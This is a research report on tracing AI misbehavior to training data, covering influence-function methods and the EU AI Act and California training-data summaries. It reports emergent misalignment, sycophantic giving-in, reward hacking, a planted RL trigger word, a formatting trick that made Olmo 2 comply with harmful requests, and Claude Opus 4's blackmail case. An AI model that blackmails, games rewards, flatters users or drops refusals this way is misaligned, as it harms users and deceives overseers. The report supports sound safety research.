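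*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) found that TRAK could pick out sentences stating a given fact from about 300 candidates but failed almost completely with 19.6 million. The paper's variant, TrackStar, normalizes the gradients and rescales them with statistics that the optimizer (the program that updates the weights) kept during training. Its top passages raised the probability of the model's answers more than those from a keyword search, but keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact. For a completion stating that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, TrackStar's top passage was a genealogy entry for a Lars Johan Larsson. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that results conflict on other benchmarks about whether keyword search or gradients work better.

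LoRIF, from January 2026, adds two low-rank approximations, which replace a large matrix with the product of much thinner ones. The shortened gradient of an example is a small matrix for each layer, and LoRIF stores it as two thin matrices. A 256-by-256 matrix can be stored as two columns of 256 numbers, which take up 128 times less space. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature. On GPT-2 small, storing matrices one number wide cut storage from 2,298 to 17 GiB, but the LDS fell from 0.35 to 0.21. The saved space can be used to store longer gradients. On Olmo 3's 7-billion-weight model, LoRIF used less than half of LoGRA's storage and did nearly twice as well on a test of its top examples.

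All of these methods except TracIn work from the finished model or something close to it. MAGIC instead reruns training and traces each example's effect through every step. Quirke and colleagues compared several methods on GPT-2 using 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98, while SOURCE, which approximates the same calculation from a few checkpoints, had 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. Scores are comparable only within one experiment, since EK-FAC scored 0.39 in the tests of LoRIF, but the gap here is very large. It suggests that access to the training run would improve attribution much more than a better formula for the finished model would.

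### The largest runs

In August 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to a model with 52 billion weights, but they had enough computing power to search only a fraction of its pretraining corpus. In October 2024, Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search a complete corpus of 160 billion tokens, divided into 365 million examples, for a model with 8 billion weights. Their index held 65,536 numbers per example, or about 24 trillion in total, which would fill 48 terabytes at two bytes each. The computing TrackStar requires grows in proportion to both model size and corpus size, so a similar run on the larger Olmo 3 model would take roughly 150 times as much.

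Li, Le and colleagues have worked with the largest model so far, the 70-billion-weight Apertus. They covered only its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples and cut each one to 512 tokens. The index took 186 to 200 hours to build on two H200 chips and filled 334 to 1,335 GiB, depending on the settings. After that, a batch of 1,000 queries took 4 to 14 minutes. At the same indexing speed, covering the 15 trillion tokens of Apertus's pretraining would take around three million chip-hours. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also uses fine-tuning data, for models of up to 32 billion weights.

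Calculating an LDS at these sizes takes too much compute to be practical. Chang and colleagues introduced a check that needs less, the tail-patch test, which trains the finished model for one more step on a top-ranked example and measures whether the output becomes more likely. On GPT-2 small, gradient methods that score well on LDS also do well on the tail-patch test. But the tail-patch test adds data at the end of training, so it can't show that the output would have been less likely without the example.

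### What each input requires

| Input | What an outsider needs to compute it | What the developer could supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the behavior | The weights, and prompts and outputs that show the behavior | The gradient itself |
| Gradient on a training example | The weights and the raw example | A compressed gradient, or only the score |
| Curvature | The weights and the whole dataset, or in practice a representative sample | The fitted curvature matrices |
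| Effects along the training run | Checkpoints; for the most accurate methods, also the settings, the data and their order | Scores from a method such as MAGIC |
| Ranking of all examples | The weights and every example | A list of scores, with or without the text |

An outsider with an open-weight model and a substitute for the curvature could compute an influence score for a public forum post. But the formula produces a score for any text, whether or not the model trained on it, so a high score doesn't show that the post was in the training set.

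The calculation requires the raw example in the form used in training, including its formatting and a record of which tokens counted toward the loss. In fine-tuning on conversations, often only the assistant's tokens count. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of an example is an attempt together with its reward.

Outsiders can work around missing weights more easily than missing training examples. Zhang, Deng and colleagues study cases in which an outsider lacks the weights, the details of the architecture or even the ability to query the model. They sometimes get useful influence scores by using a proxy model in place of the closed one, but in every case they assume that the outsider has the full training set. They justify this assumption partly by citing the summaries that the EU AI Act requires, but those summaries don't contain the examples needed to compute gradients.

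A researcher with only part of the training data can calculate influence scores for that part, but can't tell whether the highest-scoring example is the most influential in the full training set. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found.

Methods that follow the training run depend on its checkpoints and settings. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) shows that researchers can use saved checkpoints to estimate influence across pretraining without retraining. Quirke and colleagues note that when developers publish only the final weights, as with Llama and Qwen, outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on fine-tuning they do themselves. TrackStar also uses the optimizer's statistics, which are separate from the weights.

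A developer could do the calculation itself and release only the scores. The library that Quirke and colleagues built can already stream the training data through the model and keep only each example's influence on a fixed set of queries. The outside researcher would send prompts and examples of the behavior, and the developer would return a score for each document or a total for each source. The totals would have the same problem as any sum of scores. The individual scores would be hard to interpret without the text, because a document's structure, source or wording can each lead to the same score, as Matlin and colleagues point out.

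## How well influence scores find the data behind misbehavior

Influence scores help trace a failure only if high scores mark the data that caused it. Researchers can check this by applying the removal test to the highest-scoring examples in a dataset they know to be bad. Many of these checks use emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that follows training on bad examples from a narrow domain.

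Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, as Vetter and colleagues recount. Other researchers have since produced the effect with subtly harmful medical, legal and financial advice, and with faulty rewards in reinforcement learning. Paulo and colleagues note that good examples from the same fields don't have a comparable effect, and neither does insecure code when the prompts explain that it is for teaching. An answer about ruling the world shares few words with the insecure code that led to it, so a text search wouldn't connect them.

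### Removing a fifth of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it their 44 test questions, on subjects ranging from chest pain to gender roles. Qwen3 32B graded the answers from 0 to 9, and anything below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95 percent of the answers were aligned before the fine-tuning, and about 45 percent were misaligned afterwards.

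The team ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model 12 times for each kind of removal. For comparison, the team also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a ready-made classifier of harmful text that needs no access to the model under study.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
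| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores contain some information, since both removals moved the misalignment rate in the predicted direction. The comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage, though, because every example was bad advice and the classifier could only sort them by degree. When the team mixed in an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, while the influence scores did not. Filtering with WildGuard then changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with influence scores. An outsider looking for plainly harmful examples in a mixed dataset may do as well with a classifier, which requires the text but not the model.

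Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 45 to 40 percent, because the remaining examples teach much the same thing. Training on a random 5 percent of the dataset, about 300 examples, produced as much misalignment as training on all of it. Training on only a low-scoring 5 percent still gave a misalignment rate of about 20 percent, compared with up to 60 percent for a high-scoring 5 percent.

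To test whether the scores were informative between these extremes, Paulo and colleagues divided the ranking into tenths and trained a model on each. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the top tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth, falling fairly steadily in between. The gap between removing the most and the least influential fifth also appeared with bad automotive and educational advice, and in ten other Qwen and Llama models, where it was sometimes smaller.

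The scores don't show why an example matters. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples for those traits changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did.

### Scoring a concept instead of an answer

A standard influence score is computed from particular answers, so it reflects their incidental content as well as the misbehavior. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned model recommends violent revenge and mentions identity checks and free speech law in passing. The main themes of the training examples with high standard scores for this answer included legal terms, tax relief and food.

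Their alternative scores a concept, such as "evil". They represent the concept as a direction *v* in the model's activations, along which evil and ordinary answers differ. The behavior in the influence formula then becomes

*B* = *v* · *a*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) stands for the activations on a test prompt *x*. The rest of the formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, the main themes were now slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

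Kowal and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four fine-tuning datasets: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes in the working. Each dataset was half bad and half normal. On all four, filtering by concept scores had a larger effect on how evil the retrained model's answers were than filtering by standard scores did.

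Concept scores take as long to calculate as standard ones, nearly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, not counting the curvature calculation. The paper therefore also tests two shortcuts that skip the gradients. A vector filter takes the dot product of *v* with the activations on each training example, which took 57 seconds. Projection difference first subtracts the activations for the answer the model would have given anyway, and took 142 seconds.

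Both shortcuts worked well when the bad data resembled the misbehavior, as the misaligned opinions and medical advice did. On the mathematics mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than influence scores. This is expected because the shortcuts measure similarity, and a wrong sum has little in common with an evil answer, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model's answers more evil.

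On real data, the vector filter performed better. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on conversations from OpenAssistant, a public collection written by volunteers, in which 2 to 3 percent of the data is toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. When trained on only the 5 percent of the data that the vector filter ranked as safest, the model still reached 67 for following instructions, and its evil score was 0.8. Because the evil score was low even without filtering, this is a weak test of which method finds the causes of serious misbehavior.

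### Failures that nobody planted

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, starts from an unplanned failure in Olmo 2 7B. It was published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The model refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after preference tuning it complied with many of them if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, it refused every time when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95 percent of attempts when the request also included "(no more than 50 words)".

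To trace this, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently and recorded the activations for each checkpoint's answer. They averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to get a direction for the new behavior, which they call a probe. They then calculated the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched the probe.

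Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 percent, and repeating the preference tuning cut the harmful behavior by 63 percent. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78 percent. Ranking the pairs with a probe took about 12 hours on an H100 chip, compared with 128 hours for a gradient-based method, which worked less well at this scale but better when far fewer pairs were removed.

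The five top-ranked pairs all answered requests for crude, sexual or mocking content, and in each pair the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. Ai2 used GPT-4o to grade the answers when it built the dataset, so the grader may have been the underlying cause. Xiao and Aranguri also looked for the models that had written the most suspicious answers. Removing all data from four of the 20 models reduced the behavior by 84 percent. But each ranking method picked a different four, and the 84 percent comes from the set whose removal worked best, so the result is weak evidence about which models were responsible.

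The same probe method failed on Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often the 7-billion-weight version abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during preference tuning. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 preference pairs had little effect on the rate. Only 11 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly give in to the user in any of them.

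Blank and colleagues traced the cause to how Ai2 had produced the data. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote every accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one, and the larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Olmo 3 gave in 35 percent of the time when the team trained it on these pairs alone, and 0.6 percent of the time when they swapped the accepted and rejected answers. They repeated the training with 15 pairs of teacher models, and the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained model's rate.

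No single pair looks sycophantic, so an outsider could have read the entire dataset without noticing anything wrong. Knowing which teacher model wrote the accepted answers and which wrote the rejected ones would have been enough to suggest the cause, and a developer could publish that information in one sentence.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, had similar trouble with a desirable behavior, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they selected the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples with the highest or lowest influence scores for this behavior. Deleting these examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in these examples changed the behavior much more than rewriting the answers in random examples. High scores may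 therefore mark examples that could have a large effect if rewritten, even when they have little effect as they are.

### Working without the model

All of these methods except text classifiers use the internals of the model that misbehaved. An outsider who has the training data but not the model could calculate influence on a different model and hope the ranking carries over. To test this, Paulo and colleagues ranked the bad advice with Qwen and Llama models, then used those rankings to filter Olmo 3's training data. Most of the rankings changed the misalignment rate in the right direction, but by less than Olmo 3's own ranking did.

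Influence scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Scores were not clearly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues are more optimistic about proxy models. They define five settings that restrict what the outsider has. In the first four, the outsider has both knowledge of the model's architecture (its general design) and the ability to query it, only the architecture, only the queries, or neither. In the fifth, the outsider knows the full configuration but has no trained model. For the first four settings, they trained proxies on the target's own training data and calculated TRAK scores, then calculated the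 LDS by retraining the target on 50 subsets of the data.

| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same model | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Smaller ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| | Multilayer perceptron | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer (music) | Same model | 1 | 0.46 |
| | Same design, half the layers | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same model | 1 | 0.17 |
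| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | TinyStories-GPT2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Proxies with the same design as the target worked nearly as well as the target itself, even when they were much smaller, while those with a different design did much worse. Training a proxy to imitate the target's outputs made almost no difference, so query access, which is all most outsiders have, added little. In the fifth setting, GPT-2 gave slightly better scores before fine-tuning on the training set in question than after (0.18 against 0.16), so an earlier checkpoint may sometimes substitute for the final model.

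Olmo, Qwen and Llama ranked the bad advice differently even though all three are transformers. Most commercial language models appear to be transformers too, so outsiders should be able to guess the broad architecture easily, but a proxy that matches it could still rank the data differently. One likely reason the three models' rankings diverged is that their pretraining differed, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained each proxy on the same data as its target. A good proxy for a commercial model would probably need a similar training history, which outsiders can't reproduce without the pretraining data.

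All five settings assume access to the full training data. Without it, attribution as Zhang and colleagues define it no longer works, and they write that researchers then usually turn to membership inference.

Because the pretraining data for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are secret, Vetter and colleagues substituted a million web documents from Olmo 3's corpus. They ranked the documents by how strongly they activated features linked to misalignment in those models. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or abuse. The team then had a model write questions and answers based on such documents and fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on that text. Afterward, 10.4 percent of Gemma's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0 percent when the source documents were random. The content of the documents evidently matters, but nobody outside Google can check whether Gemma trained on any of them.

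### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The datasets in these experiments are tiny compared with a pretraining corpus. Paulo and colleagues used 5,900 examples at a time, and Zhang and colleagues used no more than 5,000. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) traced refusals to 200 fine-tuning pairs in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. In most of the misalignment experiments, the researchers also knew which examples were bad, or that all of them were. An auditor who starts from a failure in a commercial model would not know whether the responsible data are in pretraining or fine-tuning, or whether any small set of examples is responsible.

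In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) pretrained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain certain facts or grammatical patterns. For each test case that only the model with the full data got right, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. They counted a sentence as a hit if it contained the fact or pattern.

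For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the sentences with the highest influence scores were relevant. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", only 30 percent were relevant, while a keyword search reached 100 percent. For facts, such as Paris being in France, at most 35 percent of the top-scoring sentences mentioned both items, and in the models trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent mentioned only one.

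Some of these misses may not be errors. Many separate mentions of Paris and France could help a model connect them, and a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help it learn reflexives. But an auditor reading the ten top-ranked documents would have trouble distinguishing an indirect cause from a mistake by the method. None of these test cases involved misbehavior. The strongest evidence about pretraining data and misalignment still comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained models on different versions of the data instead of calculating influence scores.

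Researchers have tested attribution even less in reinforcement learning, a gap that *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls critical. *SimHack* (2026) addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. To find the training prompts from which hacking could spread, it estimates how a rewarded hack on one prompt changes the probability of hacks on others.

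Behavior is harder to trace to the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-weight model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short warm-up on ten examples, the model went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, a random half of its attempts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". An earlier, very similar set of runs had shown that the attempts that earned the bonus did help cause the behavior. Removing them reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing.

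The influence methods and a ranking by gradient size alone, which ignores the behavior, both picked out the attempts that had earned the bonus more than four times as often as chance would. The bonus made rewards differ within groups of attempts, which made the gradients larger. The influence methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something, but among those steps they did hardly better than chance at finding the attempts that taught it the word.

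Nautiyal then scored attempts individually and corrected for their fluency. In three runs with identical settings, the probability that an attempt with "QZXBT" ranked above one without it was 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The second run's figure fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a fresh batch of attempts from the same model. A developer that reported scores from a single run could therefore give outsiders a result that would not hold up when repeated.

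Nautiyal had to generate new attempts for this analysis because the training logs contained only hashes (short codes computed from the text). An outside researcher would face the same obstacle with any developer that hadn't kept the original attempts, even one willing to share its data.

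## Public summaries under the EU AI Act

Influence scores, probes and removal tests all start from the training data, but the law requires most developers to publish much less than that. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model, such as GPT or Claude, on the European market must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Developers must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template and the reasons for its design.

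The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. Open-source models need a summary too, although the Act exempts them from some other paperwork. The developer must publish the summary by the time it releases the model. If it later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference. A company that adapts someone else's model must describe only the data it added. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

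### The template, field by field

Most of the form deals separately with each modality, meaning text, images, audio or video.

| Field | What the developer must state | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands per modality; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion | The exact amount, and the amount from each source |
| Dates and languages | When it last collected data; which languages the data cover | The amount in each language |
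| Public datasets | A name and link for each dataset that exceeds 3% of all the public data in its modality; a general description of the rest | The names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the modality | Who licensed what |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public; otherwise a general description | All other names |
| Scraped data | The crawler's name, purpose and behavior; the collection period; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and the individual pages |
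| User data | Yes or no, for the model itself and for other products; which products | The conversations, and how many there were |
| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; a description of any others | What each model generated |
| Other sources | A description in the developer's own words | Anything more specific |
| Copyright opt-outs | How the developer respected them | The sites it removed |
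| Illegal content | A general description of the filtering | Filters that select data for other reasons, such as quality |

The 3 percent threshold is based on dataset size, which suits pretraining data much better than post-training data. If a developer built a corpus as large as Olmo 3's 5.93-trillion-token pretraining corpus entirely from public text datasets, it would have to name only datasets larger than about 178 billion tokens. Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which make up 0.04 percent of Olmo 3's corpus, would fall far below that threshold. A public set of 2.25 million example answers, the number Ai2 used for fine-tuning, would also fall below it unless the answers averaged about 79,000 tokens each. A dataset that greatly changed the model's behavior could therefore go unnamed and be covered only by the general description of other datasets.

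The size bands also provide little information, since the middle one spans a factor of 10,000 and the top one has no upper limit. Kieran Maynard, who collects the summaries in a dataset on his blog, points out that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro fall into the same band as an open model with 3 billion parameters.

The list of domains could be much more useful, because a researcher could search it for the old health forum. If a developer's crawler took text from 10 million domains, the list would name the top 10 percent, or one million. (Small companies need list only 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.) But the list wouldn't show which pages the crawler took or whether they survived filtering. It also excludes sites whose text reached the model only through a public dataset such as Common Crawl. The European Commission recommends that developers answer when copyright holders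 or others with a legitimate interest ask about scraped domains outside the list, but this is voluntary.

Some of the omissions are deliberate. Under point 22 of the notice, developers need not disclose the exact mix of data sources. Under point 26, the AI Office checks whether they filled in the form correctly, not whether a model trained on particular works. The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, including the "precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which someone tracing a failure often needs to know.

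The Commission counts researchers among the people the summaries should help. Point 11 mentions academics who want to evaluate a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". Under point 13, the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning.

No field in the public summary covers the reward signal. The instructions for synthetic data mention AI feedback in reinforcement learning, and those for other sources mention data that people generate for reinforcement learning, but a developer can complete both fields without stating what it rewarded. A grader that is ordinary software, such as the programs that run test cases for Olmo 3's code, doesn't clearly belong in either field.

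### What developers have published

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) divides the template into 242 metrics. The field for the developer's name and contact details, for example, becomes two metrics. An evaluator scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for importance, and a second person verifies the result. Metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency grade, and those for accessibility and comprehension produce a usefulness grade. Optional fields count too, so a developer that completes only the required ones loses points.

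The grades for transparency and usefulness don't measure whether a researcher could trace a failure. "Usefulness" here means that people can use the summary to exercise their legal rights, as a publisher might after discovering that a developer had scraped its site. Bria AI states that it trained its image generator Bria 3.2 only on licensed data, for which the template requires little more than a "yes". Its summary still got a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness.

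In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, but they found four from smaller developers. Besides Bria's, these covered Apertus (A for transparency, A+ for usefulness), Hugging Face's SmolLM3 (B+ for both) and the Polish model Bielik (B+ and C+). They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which got a D and an F. Microsoft had answered a question about whether the model had trained on public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

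Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had listed the websites it scraped. Most developers that used Common Crawl, an archive of separate crawls from different dates, didn't say which version they used. By December, the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

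| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
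| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Developers that publish their training data tend to get good grades for their summaries. Publishing only the weights doesn't guarantee a good summary. DeepSeek, for example, does this and got poor grades.

The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it couldn't find one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This count is preliminary. Developers can use one summary for several models if the content would be identical, so another model's summary may already cover some of the 46. The lab also had trouble finding the summaries that had been published. OpenAI, for instance, linked to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act instead of from each model's documentation.

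### GPT-6 Astra and Apertus 1.5

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without specifying which crawls. OpenAI describes kinds of sites, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals", instead of listing domains as the template requires. It also added a third box, "Other", to the yes-or-no question about licensed data and ticked it, explaining that its partnerships may include access to non-public archives.

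Some of the answers are hard to interpret. OpenAI says its crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, which begins more than two years before the company existed, and doesn't explain whose crawls the early material came from. It answers no to training on users' interactions with the model, but yes to training on data from its other products, including ChatGPT and Codex. The first answer may mean that nobody outside the company had used GPT-6 Astra before its release.

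OpenAI is more specific about synthetic data. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources, and says specialized internal and third-party models may have written examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. It also says experienced professionals created examples of office work. It doesn't give amounts for any of this data or explain how it graded the model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

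The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus 1.5 reports 17 trillion tokens of text. It names and links to six large text datasets, including FineWeb-2, which is a multilingual collection drawn from Common Crawl, and a collection of laws, contracts and court decisions. It also links to a list of all the pretraining datasets. The institute links to the code that prepared the data for the first version and says it will release the text code for the new version soon. In an optional field, it explains that about one token in 50 has no prediction target, which keeps the model from memorizing long passages. Someone calculating influence scores would need to know this.

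The institute also leaves gaps. It says it used crawlers and synthetic data but gives no details of either. A reader can't tell which models generated Apertus's synthetic data, although OpenAI discloses at least part of this for GPT-6 Astra.

In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the section with the blank crawler fields 2 percent for transparency, which pulled the whole summary down to 54 percent, a C. It gave the section with the missing synthetic-data details 100 percent. The lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) had given that model's summary 68 percent, a C+, in July, so a model with open training data briefly ranked below a closed one for transparency. Apertus 1.5 has since risen to a B+, but researchers who want to trace a failure should look at what a summary contains rather than rely on its grade.

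To trace the home remedy in Apertus, a researcher could download FineWeb-2 and search it for the forum posts. She could then use the published code to check whether the posts would have passed the filters. For GPT-6 Astra, she could search Common Crawl but wouldn't know which crawls OpenAI used or which pages it kept. If OpenAI filters as heavily as Ai2 did, a match would be weak evidence that the model trained on the page.

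Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is vaguer in places than OpenAI's document. Its answer about the most relevant domains includes the fact that some end in .com, .org and .net. It attributes synthetic data to "large language models" and other broad types without naming any specific model. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the summary's section on synthetic and other data 51 percent for transparency, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic does mention "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" but doesn't describe them.

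### California's AB 2013

A similar California law, AB 2013 or the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), it requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets in twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired them, whether they contain private or copyrighted material, and whether any are synthetic. Developers must also describe how they cleaned, filtered or otherwise changed the data, whereas the EU template leaves out filtering for quality.

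The first filings have been vague. OpenAI's filing lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labeled data and user data. The same list would fit many commercial models, so it doesn't help explain why one misbehaves and another doesn't. xAI is challenging the law in court.

Orr doubts that more detailed lists would be enough to hold developers to account, because such lists would show what is in a dataset but not why the developer included it. For example, outsiders know that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run web crawlers, but not how those crawlers find and prioritize new pages. He also objects that documentation written afterwards makes a messy series of decisions look tidy. His concern is accountability, but the same problem arises in tracing a failure caused by a decision about training rather than by a document in the corpus.

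### The goblins and the blackmail

According to OpenAI's investigation, the goblin habit seems to have started with the reward for the Nerdy personality. The most convincing evidence is that attempts with creature words tended to score higher, but the template has no field for this. Even if OpenAI had filled in every field perfectly for GPT-5.4, a reader might have seen fantasy and gaming sites in the list of scraped domains and concluded that the model had picked up the habit there. The field for synthetic data might have given a better clue, by showing that earlier OpenAI models had written some of the training data. That could explain how the habit passed from one model to the next, but not how it began.

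A reader of the summary wouldn't have learned about the repair either. OpenAI could have removed the reward and filtered goblins out of the training data without changing its answer in any required field, because a reward isn't a data source and goblins aren't illegal content.

A summary can also cover several versions of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) applies to GPT-5.5 "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". More reinforcement learning on the same tasks could change a later release without changing the summary, much as the extra training steps changed Olmo 3. The AI Accountability Lab gave this summary its highest transparency score, 93 percent, for the section on synthetic and other data. That section contains both fields whose instructions mention reinforcement learning, so a developer can score very well on it without disclosing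 any reward.

Claude Opus 4, the model in the blackmail case, came out in May 2025, so Anthropic has until August 2027 to publish its summary. A perfect summary would probably name Common Crawl and might list some sites that carry science fiction. That would make stories about evil AI a possible cause of the blackmail, but the same would be true of almost any model trained on the open web. Readers still couldn't estimate how much of the corpus such stories made up. Tice and colleagues had their corpus and could at least estimate how much text about AI it contained, but a summary that followed the template would not provide a comparable figure for Claude.

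A detailed summary might have included a hint of the explanation Anthropic favors, a gap in safety training. If Anthropic had said in a free-text field that this training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, a reader could have suspected that Claude would behave less safely once it had access to a company's email. But the template doesn't require that much detail, and even with it the reader couldn't have ruled out Anthropic's other two hypotheses.

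### What a summary can do

Recital 107 of the AI Act, which explains the duty to publish a summary, emphasizes helping people, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. Tracing failures was never the template's main purpose. The recital calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the European Commission describes the template as a "common minimal baseline" to which developers can add as much as they like. A newspaper checking whether a crawler took its articles does not need to see the reward signal. The template's design is defensible as a way to help people enforce their rights, but it fits poorly with the Commission's hope that researchers will use the summaries to study risks and harms.

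Researchers tracing a model failure can use a summary to confirm that a source was in the training data, but they can rarely use it to rule a source out, because the developer doesn't have to name licensed data, smaller public datasets or most of the domains it scraped.

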